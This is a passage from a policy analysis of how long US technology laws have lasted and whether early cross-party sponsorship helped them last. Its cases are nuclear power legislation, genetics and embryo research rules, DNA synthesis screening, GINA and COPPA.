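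The losing Democrats got an early chance to undo the act when they won both chambers in November 1954, while anger over public power was still fresh. They could expect Eisenhower to veto a repeal, and they tried to add to the act instead. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee and Holifield sponsored a bill directing the commission to build six large nuclear plants in different regions. It passed the Senate easily and failed in the House by twelve votes.

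Private ownership faced a harder test in 1961, when Democrats held Congress and the presidency and no longer had to fear a Republican veto, but they kept it. In 1962 the commission under President John F. Kennedy invited industry to design, build and operate large nuclear plants, with the government paying a capped share and companies paying the rest. By then utilities and manufacturers had committed money to reactors, and the administration's plans relied on these companies. This fits Patashnik's point about investment after a law passes.

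The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and during the 1960s a growing number of critics argued that its safety rules were too weak. The Energy Reorganization Act, signed in October 1974, abolished the commission and divided its work between two new agencies. One took over research and promotion, which later passed to the Department of Energy, and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over licensing. Congress had dropped the ban on private ownership of fissionable material in 1964, and it abolished the Joint Committee during the 1970s.

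The regime of 1946 and 1954 lasted 28 years if measured by the life of its agency. But since 1954, private companies have needed a federal license before building or running a reactor, and that requirement is still in force. By that measure, the 1954 act, which had sponsors from one party and passed after a filibuster, is one of the most durable technology laws in the country.

### The Price–Anderson Act of 1957

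A single accident could bankrupt a nuclear company, so suppliers and utilities wanted a limit on their liability as well as permission to build reactors. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that, from the beginning, people generally thought commercial nuclear power would require such a limit. Anderson used this need as leverage in March 1957, when he warned the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, that the liability bill would not advance until the administration cooperated with the Joint Committee. The commission soon gave the committee authority over its reactor projects.

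Price and Anderson, both Democrats, then introduced the Price-Anderson bill. Holifield, another Democrat, wrote separate views on it, which are in a 1957 file in the Congressional Archives' *Atomic Energy, Joint Committee on. Indemnity*. The House passed the bill on July 1 and the Senate on August 16, "with little controversy or discussion", according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability* (2023). Eisenhower signed it on September 2. The bill therefore had sponsors from only one party, but both parties helped enact it and, judging by that account, there was hardly any partisan fight.

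U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957) required operators to buy as much liability insurance as private companies would sell. Above that amount, the government would pay up to $500 million per accident, and nobody could be liable for more than the private and federal money combined. Its stated purpose was to protect the public and encourage the development of the industry.

Authority to cover new reactors had an end date, so Congress has had to decide repeatedly whether to continue it.

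| Renewal | How Congress passed it | New end date for reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Separate act | August 1977 |
| 1975 | Separate act | August 1987 |
| 1988 | Separate act, after a lapse | August 2002 |
| 2003 | In a spending act, after a lapse | December 2003 |
| 2005 | In a broad energy act, after a lapse | December 2025 |
| 2024 | In a spending act | December 2065 |

In *H.R. 8631*, a memo to President Gerald Ford, Cannon (1975) named Representatives Price and Anderson as the sponsors of the 1975 renewal. This Anderson was probably John Anderson, an Illinois Republican on the Joint Committee, rather than the senator of 1957, who had retired. If so, the renewal had early cross-party sponsorship. It was also the first renewal to expire before Congress replaced it.

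Congress has changed the terms of the Price-Anderson Act a good deal. The 1975 act began to phase out government payments for power plant accidents. The 1988 act raised the liability limit for a plant from about $715 million to about $7.3 billion, according to Brown's *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021). These would count as major changes in a study of amendments, but the central bargain, which guarantees compensation for the public in exchange for a cap on what companies can owe, has survived for 69 years.

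The industry's dependence on the cap explains this better than the sponsors do. Price died in 1988 and Clinton Anderson left the Senate in 1973, so neither was there for the renewals of 2005 and 2024, but the companies were. Before the 1988 and 2005 renewals, contractors at the government's nuclear sites told Congress that they would refuse the work without protection. Brown wrote his history for a group of those contractors, so he had reason to stress this, but the Department of Energy (2023) also told Congress that the protection had no "equivalent and adequate alternative". Victims depend on the protection too, because ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*.

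The industry depended on the law but could probably tolerate a lapse, because licensed plants kept their coverage for life. A lapse affected only new plants, and hardly anyone was building those in the early 2000s. The Energy Department's contractors were more exposed, because their contracts typically last five years or less and each new one needs coverage. When authority for both groups ran out on August 1, 2002, Congress restored it after four months for the contractors, who needed it sooner, and after nearly seven for new reactors. Reactor authority lapsed again at the end of 2003, this time for 19 months.

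Opponents see the same dependence as an argument against the law. Beyond Nuclear's *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* argues that Congress would not have renewed the liability cap for 40 years if it believed the industry's claim that new reactors are inherently safe. The group has not been able to stop a renewal.

The Price–Anderson Act is an imperfect model for safety regulation because the companies it covers want to keep it. They would have no such reason to support a law that only imposed costs. But the Act also requires them to carry insurance, and that costly requirement has lasted alongside the cap on their liability. This suggests that a duty may be more likely to survive in a law that also gives the regulated companies something they need.

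### The ADVANCE Act and the 2025 orders

The ADVANCE Act, which is meant to speed up the licensing of new kinds of reactor, had sponsors from both parties from the start. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced it in March 2023 with two Democrats, Tom Carper of Delaware and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. A committee approved it 16–3 that May, and the Senate passed it 86–11 in July as part of the annual defense bill, according to Nucleation Capital, an investment firm. But the final defense bill left it out, according to E&E News' *How a nuclear bill became this Congress’ first big energy win*.

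The sponsors tried again in 2024. Objections from some Democrats delayed the bill in the Senate that spring, according to E&E News' *Nuclear bill stumbles in face of Democratic opposition*. Congress passed it as part of a bill on grants to fire departments, by 393 to 13 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate, and President Joe Biden signed it in July. The law's official sponsor is therefore Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who introduced the fire bill.

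The act told the NRC to review applications faster and to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. It added little to the NRC's protection from political pressure. That protection came mainly from the 1974 act, which gave commissioners fixed terms and let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

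On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One, Executive Order 14300, required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* summarizes the order's aim as refocusing the agency on encouraging new nuclear power. In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, who said the president had given no cause. When government funding lapsed that autumn, the NRC stopped normal operations but announced that essential work under the order would continue.

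As part of the rewriting, the agency proposed a 553-page rule in July 2026. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described it as possibly the agency's most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation. According to Newsroom America, the agency proposed a second broad package in September that would change the oversight of existing plants as well as the licensing of new ones.

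The first major change to reactor regulations under the order became final on October 22. It lets applicants for commercial licenses use test data from reactors built for the Energy Department or the military. In response to 136 distinct comments on its proposal, the NRC clarified that applicants must still meet every legal requirement. They must also identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports. Eight days later the agency finalized faster procedures for hearings on contested licenses. Most cases should now take about a year and the simplest about six months, according to Newsroom America.

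A rule announced on November 12 is the clearest test of what statutory text can protect. The Atomic Energy Act establishes the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts who advise the NRC on reactor hazards. An executive order cannot abolish a committee created by statute, and the committee still exists, but the new rule limits its reviews to safety-significant issues, including those involving "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support of the change, so the rule is not plainly an attack on the committee. However, a later chairman who disagreed with the change would still have a smaller role than before.

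The law's text has protected the institutions better than their independence. Companies still need a license from the NRC, and the expert committee still meets. But the Atomic Energy Act mostly leaves the NRC to decide how much safety is enough and how closely to check for it, and an administration can change those decisions without a vote in Congress. Nobody can yet say whether the changes have made reactors less safe, because most of the reactors they are meant to speed up have not been built. Supporters of the changes argue that the old reviews spent time on matters with little bearing on safety.

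The orders are also hard to classify as an attack on the ADVANCE Act, since both aim to speed up licensing. When Trump signed the orders, Capito, the act's lead sponsor, chaired the Senate committee that oversees the NRC, while Carper had retired. A sponsor in the majority is well placed to defend a law, but Capito had little reason to resist orders that pushed the agency toward the faster licensing she had sought in her own bill.

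### Sponsors and final votes

The final votes are a poor guide to how long these laws lasted. In the House, where both votes were closer than in the Senate, the 1946 act got 77% and the 1954 act got 60%. Yet the federal monopoly created in 1946 ended after eight years, while the licensing duty created by the 1954 act is now 72 years old. Two laws cannot overturn Maltzman and Shipan's finding on narrow margins, but they show how far a change in technology or in the industry's interests can outweigh the margin.

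These cases cannot show whether early cross-party sponsorship helps a law last. The laws of 1946, 1954 and 1957 each began with lead sponsors from only one party, so sponsorship cannot explain why they fared differently. The ADVANCE Act had sponsors from both parties from the start, but it is only two years old. The cases do show that early cross-party sponsorship is not necessary, since a regulatory law can last for decades without it.

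Obernolte and Trahan could reply that their claim is about who writes a law, which would make the 1954 act a weaker counterexample. Democrats on the Joint Committee had agreed to private ownership of reactors before the filibuster began, and the final text included public-power preferences that their side wanted. Someone looking only at the bill's sponsors would have classed it as purely Republican.

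## Genetic engineering, embryo research and genetic discrimination

Several federal rules on genetics have lasted for decades without early cross-party sponsorship, and several bills that had it never became law. Congress never voted on the oldest of these rules, a set of research guidelines.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a lab and infect people. Scientists paused the riskiest experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on safety rules. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines that built on that meeting.

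The guidelines ranked experiments by their likely danger and banned the most dangerous ones. Among those allowed, riskier experiments required stronger physical containment, from an ordinary lab bench up to a sealed room with filtered air, and often a weakened strain of bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. Labs had to comply if they wanted NIH money, but companies spending their own money did not.

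Senator Ted Kennedy thought the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. In late 1975 he proposed a commission to study recombinant DNA and other scientific advances. Two Republicans, Richard Schweiker of Pennsylvania and Jacob Javits of New York, cosponsored the proposal, but the Senate did not pass it.

By early 1977 most people in the debate expected Congress to regulate the research, and they argued mainly about how. That spring Kennedy introduced S. 1217, which the Carter administration had drafted. The copy of the Congressional Record entry filed with Latker's *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* lists no other sponsor. Kennedy then reworked the bill to create a federal commission that would license and inspect research facilities, a plan that Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* attacked as a threat to promising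 science. In the House, Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat, led the effort. The transcript of House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977) shows that the director of NIH testified before his health subcommittee on March 17. Rogers later backed a broader bill, H.R. 7897. Members of Congress introduced about sixteen bills on the subject within a few years.

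None of them became law, mainly because the fear behind them faded. Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that the expected law would cover industry labs for the first time. It also quoted the molecular geneticist Norton Zinder pleading with senators to act with extreme care and without haste. Over the following months, researchers gathered evidence that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria could not easily become dangerous. Scientists lobbied hard, arguing that nobody had been hurt and that a licensing bureaucracy would slow basic research. Supporters of a law also disagreed about whether it should override stricter local rules, such as those in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Kennedy abandoned his own bill in September 1977. A modest interim bill, which would have extended the NIH guidelines to everyone, failed in 1978.

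Democrats held the presidency, the House and more than 60 Senate seats, so they could have passed a law alone if they had still wanted one. The lack of Republican cosponsors therefore does not explain why no law passed.

The guidelines lasted decades longer than the bills. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as the evidence improved, and it was still amending them in 2024. Universities set up biosafety committees to review experiments, and NIH could punish violations by withdrawing grant funding. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost NIH funding in 1981 after trying gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval. Many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

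Experiments still had to be reviewed and contained after NIH relaxed its 1976 guidelines, although by a strict measure each relaxation weakened the rule, and the guidelines arguably lasted only two years. NIH could match the requirements to the evidence without asking Congress. A statute that fixed the 1976 containment levels would probably have provoked a campaign for repeal as soon as scientists found them excessive.

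### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can now order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence, and a malicious customer could order parts of a dangerous virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that scientists showed in 2002 that they could build poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and that private groups had developed software to screen orders within a few years. The federal health department issued guidance for suppliers in 2010, but it was voluntary.

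In April 2024 the White House science office took the approach NIH had used in 1976. Under its framework, researchers with federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The framework carried out part of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. On May 5, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

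In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to put the screening requirement into law. It argued that "policy whiplash between administrations" could otherwise undermine the market incentives that lead suppliers to adopt screening.

The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. It is stricter than the policy it replaced, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks. Suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, through screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check who their customers are, report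 flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines that print DNA in a lab must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The screening duty survived a change of party in the White House and became stronger, although it had neither a statute nor sponsors. But for 18 months after Trump's order, labs and suppliers knew that the rules would change but not how. The next president could change the new policy just as easily, and it makes NIST's work depend on available funding. It also leaves out privately funded labs, as the 1976 guidelines did. That gap matters more for screening, because someone who wants to build a weapon is unlikely to seek federal funding.

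Only Congress can close the gap, and most of the recent attempts have had sponsors from both parties. In 2023 John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a Senate bill. In their one-page summary, *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023), they complained that the health department had not updated its voluntary guidance since 2010. Senators added the text to a larger pandemic preparedness package, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, but that package expired at the end of the Congress.

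Two bills pending in late 2026 would make screening mandatory for suppliers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it as S. 3741 on January 29 for himself and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced a House bill of the same name, H.R. 10197, on August 31. MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update 09.04.26* (2026), a trade association newsletter, lists the House bill's main duties, including verifying customers, screening orders against a federal list of high-risk sequences and reporting suspected misuse. Each bill went to a committee, and neither had passed its chamber when NTI reviewed them on November 12. Both will expire when the current Congress ends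 in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two texts and aim for enactment early in the next Congress.

Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a third bill, H.R. 3029, in April 2025 with Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican (U.S. House of Representatives, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2026). It passed the House and reached the Senate on July 21, 2026. The bill would give NIST $5 million a year to research screening and develop standards (BillTrack50, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*). All three bills had early cross-party sponsorship, but only the one that imposes no duty on any company has passed a chamber.

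The mandatory bills have unusual support from the companies they would regulate. FAI, a think tank, helped organize an open letter calling for such a law. Its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers among the signers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to want a mandate, because they compete with firms that skip the expense. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, identifies industry backing and the parties' shared concern for national security as the main sources of momentum. She also names gridlock in Congress as an obstacle and warns that an industry this closely involved could capture its regulator. If a mandate passes, firms that have paid for screening will want their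 competitors to keep paying too, and their support may protect the law better than its sponsors can.

### The embryo research rider

The Dickey–Wicker Amendment is a rider on the yearly spending bill for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH. It forbids spending that year's money on creating human embryos for research, or on research in which embryos are "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk of injury" beyond a set limit (quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Congressional Activity on hESC Research*).

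The rider began as a reaction to a 1994 NIH panel's recommendation to fund some embryo research, including some that would create embryos for the purpose. President Bill Clinton rejected funding for the creation of embryos, but Republicans won Congress that November and wanted to block funding for the rest as well. The rider is named after Republican Representatives Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. It became law in 1996 as part of a budget measure (Kearl, *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*). Clinton signed that measure, so the coalition that enacted the rider included both parties, even though the idea came from Republicans.

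Congress has renewed the rider every year since, without "substantial alteration" according to a law journal article, *Sherley v. Sebelius*. This is surprising because the rider lapses with each year's funding. In 2009 and 2010 Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, with around 60 Senate seats, and many of them supported embryo research. President Barack Obama lifted his predecessor's limits on stem cell funding in March 2009 and signed a spending act containing the rider the same week.

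Unlike most sunsets, this one helps the provision's supporters. Congress has to pass a spending bill, and its drafters normally start from last year's text, so the rider stays in unless someone removes it. Removing it would start a dispute over embryos that could delay funding for hospitals and medical research.

A similar rider shows how strong this habit is. Since fiscal 2016, the agriculture spending bill, which also funds the Food and Drug Administration, has barred the agency from approving research that edits the genes of human embryos. In May 2019, a Democratic-controlled House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft. Republican Robert Aderholt moved to restore it, and the full committee agreed by voice vote (Roll Call, *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*, 2019). The committee then approved the whole bill 29–21 along party lines.

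Dickey–Wicker has also lasted because the government found a way to fund embryonic stem cell research under it. Embryonic stem cells come from embryos but are not embryos. In 1999 the health department's top lawyer concluded that NIH could therefore fund research on the cells if someone else paid for the step that destroyed the embryo. President George W. Bush limited this funding to existing cell lines, and Obama removed the limit. In 2010 a federal judge ruled that the rider forbade such funding altogether, but an appeals court disagreed the next year. The research that the government could fund thus changed repeatedly under nearly the same wording. Scientists who wanted to derive new lines could turn to private donors or to states such as California, whose voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. If the rider had shut down the whole field, its opponents would have had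 much more reason to fight to remove it.

Supporters now describe the rider as bipartisan. The CBN opinion piece *This Key Barrier to Experimenting on America's Youngest Humans* calls it a "bipartisan policy" and notes that Clinton signed it. That label fairly describes 30 years of renewals but is misleading about who first sponsored the rider.

### The cloning bans

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, and few American politicians wanted anyone to clone a person. Clinton proposed a ban that year but could not find a sponsor in Congress, according to BioWorld's *Dolly, FDA Reform Keep Biotech In Congressional Spotlight*. In January 1998, Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, said he planned to clone humans. Senate Republicans rushed a ban to the floor the next month, but the bill fell well short of the 60 votes it needed because patient groups and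 researchers feared it would also stop medical work.

Later bills to ban cloning had sponsors from both parties. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, introduced H.R. 2505 on July 16, 2001, and *Bill Summary & Status for the 107th Congress* shows that two Democrats, Bart Stupak of Michigan and Dennis Kucinich of Ohio, cosponsored it that day. The House passed the bill 265–162 two weeks later. In the Senate, Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, worked with Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat. The House passed Weldon's ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155, but the Senate did not vote on it either time. Four of these sponsors tried again in 2005, as Progress Educational Trust's *New federal anti cloning bill introduced in US* reported, but neither chamber voted.

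These bills failed because their opponents had a cross-party coalition too. Weldon's bill would have banned all human cloning, including cloning embryos for research. James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Peter Deutsch, a Florida Democrat, wanted to ban only the cloning of babies. Their version lost 174–231 in 2003, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. In the Senate, Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, led a similar bill. Both sides wanted to ban the cloning of babies, but neither would accept the other's position on research cloning. The US still has no federal statute against cloning a human being.

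Both bills had early Republican and Democratic sponsors, so both would have passed a test for cross-party support. That sponsorship showed that the disagreement did not follow party lines, but did nothing to settle it.

Appropriations riders achieved some of what the bans could not. Dickey–Wicker counts cloned embryos as embryos, so it bars federal health funding for research cloning. In 2004 Weldon secured a rider barring the patent office from issuing patents on human organisms. Congress renewed it each year and made it permanent in 2011.

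### The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act

As scientists began to identify genes that raise the risk of disease, people worried that they could lose their insurance or their job because of a test result. In December 1995, Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat with a degree in microbiology, introduced the first version of what became the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, or GINA. The bill's title, as listed in the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)*, shows that it covered only health insurance. Olympia Snowe, a Maine Republican, introduced a Senate bill the following year. From then on, the proposal had a leading sponsor from each party in every Congress.

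| Congress | Lead House sponsor | Lead Senate sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | Slaughter (D) | Snowe (R) | Neither chamber passed the bill |
| 1997–98 | Slaughter (D) | Snowe (R) | Neither chamber passed the bill |
| 1999–2000 | Slaughter (D) | Snowe (R), with a rival bill from Tom Daschle (D) | Neither chamber passed the bill |
| 2001–02 | Slaughter (D) | Snowe (R), with a rival bill from Daschle (D) | Neither chamber passed the bill |
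| 2003–04 | Slaughter (D) | Snowe (R) | Senate passed it 95–0; no House vote |
| 2005–06 | Judy Biggert (R), with Slaughter | Snowe (R) | Senate passed it 98–0; no House vote |
| 2007–08 | Slaughter (D) | Snowe (R) | Became law |

Congress acted quickly on one part of the problem, genetic discrimination in insurance. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 was the first federal law to address it, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The law barred group health plans from excluding a member because of genetic information, but it left large gaps, especially for people who bought their own coverage, and did not cover hiring.

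Slaughter's 1999 bill extended its coverage to employment, and Snowe's did the same in 2002. By 2003 senators of both parties had agreed on one text, which gave workers much the same procedures and remedies as existing civil rights law. No senator voted against it that year or in 2005. President Bush had said in 2001 that he supported such a law.

The bill stalled in the House. Employers' groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that existing law was enough and that a new one would bring needless lawsuits, and health insurers also objected. Three committees had jurisdiction over the bill, and the Congressional Record shows that they split the time equally when the House finally debated it. While Republicans controlled the House, none of the three sent the bill to the floor, and the leadership did not bring it up. The Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Senate, House Committees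 Examine Genetic Discrimination* reports that the bill the Senate passed in 2005 expired without House action. The lead House sponsor that year was a Republican, but this made no visible difference.

Democrats won the House in November 2006, and Slaughter became chair of the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debate. In January 2007 she reintroduced the bill with 143 cosponsors, according to the Congressional Research Service. *H.R. 493 The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2007* notes that the text was identical to the one the Senate had passed in the previous Congress, so changes to the text don't explain the bill's new success. The House passed it 420–3 in April.

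A Senate committee had approved Snowe's version 19–2 in January 2007, but Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, blocked a quick vote for months. In March 2008 the House added the text to a bill on mental health insurance to keep up the pressure on the Senate. Senators finally agreed on changes, one of which made clearer that workers could not use the employment half of the law to sue an employer over violations by its health plan. The Senate passed the bill 95–0 on April 24 and the House 414–1 on May 1, as Lorman's *Legislation to Ban Discrimination Based on Genetic Information Passed by Congress* (2008) reports. Bush signed it three weeks later.

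The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 is narrow. It bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse coverage or set prices, and employers from using it in hiring, firing and other employment decisions. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, or employers with fewer than 15 workers. It protects healthy people who have a genetic risk of a disease, but does not cover discrimination based on a disease someone already has. Workers also cannot bring a claim under it merely because a neutral policy disadvantages people with certain genes.

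Slaughter's first bill already left out life insurance, though people often describe the omission as a concession made to get the law passed. If it was a concession, she made it before she had anyone to negotiate with, when it would have left little trace in the record. The later bargaining over employment is easier to follow because one can compare the texts.

Congress has not repealed or narrowed GINA's main duties since passing the act in 2008. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces its employment provisions, receives a few hundred GINA complaints each year, out of tens of thousands in total. In 2015 a jury in Atlanta found in favor of two warehouse workers whose employer had demanded cheek swabs to find out who was leaving feces around the building. The judge had ruled that the act covered the tests even though they had nothing to do with disease.

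The most serious threat to GINA was a bill on workplace wellness programs, in which employers reward workers for sharing health information or penalize them for refusing. Virginia Foxx, a North Carolina Republican who chaired the House committee on education and the workforce, introduced H.R. 1313 in March 2017. It would have exempted many of these programs from GINA's limits, allowing employers to charge workers up to 30% more for insurance if they declined to hand over genetic information. Her committee approved the bill within a week, 22–17, along party lines.

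Ron Paul of Texas, the only member who voted against GINA on final passage, had left Congress by then, so the attempt to weaken the law came from a party that had supported it almost unanimously nine years earlier. GINA's leading Republican sponsors, Snowe and Biggert, had also left, and Slaughter was in the minority. Geneticists and patient groups strongly opposed the bill, and it never reached the House floor. It would also have needed at least eight Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. The episode gives little support to the idea that sponsors defend a law, since most of them had left Congress.

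Agency rules posed a different risk to GINA. In 2016 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission allowed employers to offer rewards for health information about a worker's spouse, which the law treats as genetic information about the worker's family. A federal court found that the commission had not justified the size of the rewards, and the rule lapsed at the start of 2019.

GINA is secure partly because of the Affordable Care Act, which passed with only Democratic votes and, starting in 2014, barred health insurers from charging sick people more or turning them away. Insurers that cannot charge cancer patients more have little use for genetic information that only predicts cancer, so they have had less reason to attack GINA's insurance rules.

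Employers did not have to obey GINA until November 2009, nearly fourteen years after Slaughter first introduced her bill. Part of the harm from this delay fell on people who avoided useful tests. Slaughter (2013), in *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act*, presents the law as a way to encourage testing and genetic research as well as a protection against discrimination. Documented cases were rare, so it is hard to say how much open discrimination the delay allowed. In the best-known case, the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railroad secretly tested the blood of workers who had reported wrist injuries. The government sued in 2001 under disability law, and the company paid $2.2 million to settle, so those workers got a remedy without GINA.

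The wait for GINA did not broaden its protection either. In 2020, life insurers in most of the country could still ask for genetic test results. That year Florida became the first state to forbid life, disability and long-term care insurers to use them, which it could do because GINA lets states set stricter rules. Slaughter and Snowe's early partnership sustained the bill through six failed attempts, but the text that became law in 2008 was close to the one the Senate had passed without opposition in 2003. The bill's supporters spent most of those five years waiting for a different House majority.

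## Privacy law: children, broadband and the comprehensive bills

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) had a lead sponsor from each party, as GINA did, but it got through Congress in three months, whereas GINA took more than twelve years. COPPA is still in force 28 years later, which makes it one of the best examples for the view that early cross-party sponsorship produces lasting laws.

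### The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act

Senators Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat, and John McCain, an Arizona Republican, introduced S. 2326 on July 17, 1998. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, had surveyed 212 children's websites that year and found that 89% collected personal information from children, while fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. In his testimony as FTC chairman, *Protection of Children's Privacy on the World Wide Web*, Pitofsky (1998) reviewed the industry's efforts to regulate itself and concluded that a law was necessary.

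McCain chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which handled the bill, so its supporters did not have to compete for the chair's attention. In October congressional leaders added the text to a large end-of-year spending act, which President Clinton signed on October 21. That act had begun as a transportation spending bill introduced by Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, so he is the law's official sponsor.

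The same spending act contained the Child Online Protection Act, which made it a crime for commercial websites to show minors material harmful to them. An earlier House bill had combined this ban with a title on children's privacy, and ProPublica's *H.R.3783* lists 7 Democrats and 59 Republicans among its backers. Civil liberties groups sued, courts blocked the ban before it took effect, and in 2009 the Supreme Court declined to revive it. Congress had passed the ban and COPPA in a single vote, and both had support from each party. But the ban conflicted with the First Amendment because it restricted what adults could publish and read, while COPPA mainly restricted what companies could do with children's data.

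The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998* (U.S. Congress, 1998), or COPPA, protects children under 13. It applies to commercial websites and online services that are aimed at children or whose operators know a particular user is a child. Before collecting a child's personal information, the operator must post a notice online, send another directly to the parents and obtain "verifiable parental consent" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A parent can consent by signing a form or speaking to trained staff, for example, and can later see the information and have it deleted.

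The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the act. Parents cannot sue under it, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. Private lawsuits and preemption later became the main obstacles to a general privacy law, but they caused little trouble in 1998, when states had hardly any web privacy laws to override.

Congress told the FTC to write the detailed rule and review it later, as Metaverse Law's *FTC finalizes changes to COPPA Rule, expands online protections for children* describes. The rule took effect in 2000, and the FTC amended it only once before 2025, according to Benesch's *The FTC Finalizes Changes to the COPPA Rule*. That amendment took effect in 2013 and extended the rule to photographs, location data and the identifiers that companies use to track a child across websites. The amendment lasted even though its only votes came from three Democratic commissioners, with one Republican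 dissenting and another abstaining.

The second amendment faced a harder test, a change of administration before it was published. All five commissioners, three Democrats and two Republicans, approved it on January 16, 2025, according to the law firm Hunton. Four days later Trump took office and froze all rules that agencies had not yet published. Andrew Ferguson, one of the Republicans who had voted for the amendment, became the FTC's chairman. He had complained that parts of it were unclear, but he approved its publication, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Another firm, Keller and Heckman, compared the version published in April with the January version and found them substantively the same.

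The FTC's new children's privacy rule requires companies to get a parent's separate consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, and it counts biometric identifiers as personal information. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Finalizes Children’s Privacy Rule Minimizing Data Collection* (2025) reports that companies also need consent for targeted advertising and cannot keep the data indefinitely, but that the FTC dropped a proposed limit on push notifications. Companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the rule.

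This episode is fairly good evidence that support from both parties can protect a policy. Ferguson could have quietly dropped the amendment, and doing so would have been easier if he had voted against it in January. But the evidence concerns commissioners' votes, not bill sponsorship, and the 2013 amendment survived without any Republican votes. The statute also helped, because it requires the FTC to have some kind of rule.

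Administrations of both parties have enforced COPPA. Google and its subsidiary YouTube paid $170 million in 2019, during Trump's first term, to settle a case brought by the FTC and New York. Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay $275 million in 2022, under President Biden. Disney agreed to pay $10 million in 2025, during Trump's second term. However, the FTC usually brings only a few COPPA cases a year, and there are far more websites and apps than it could investigate.

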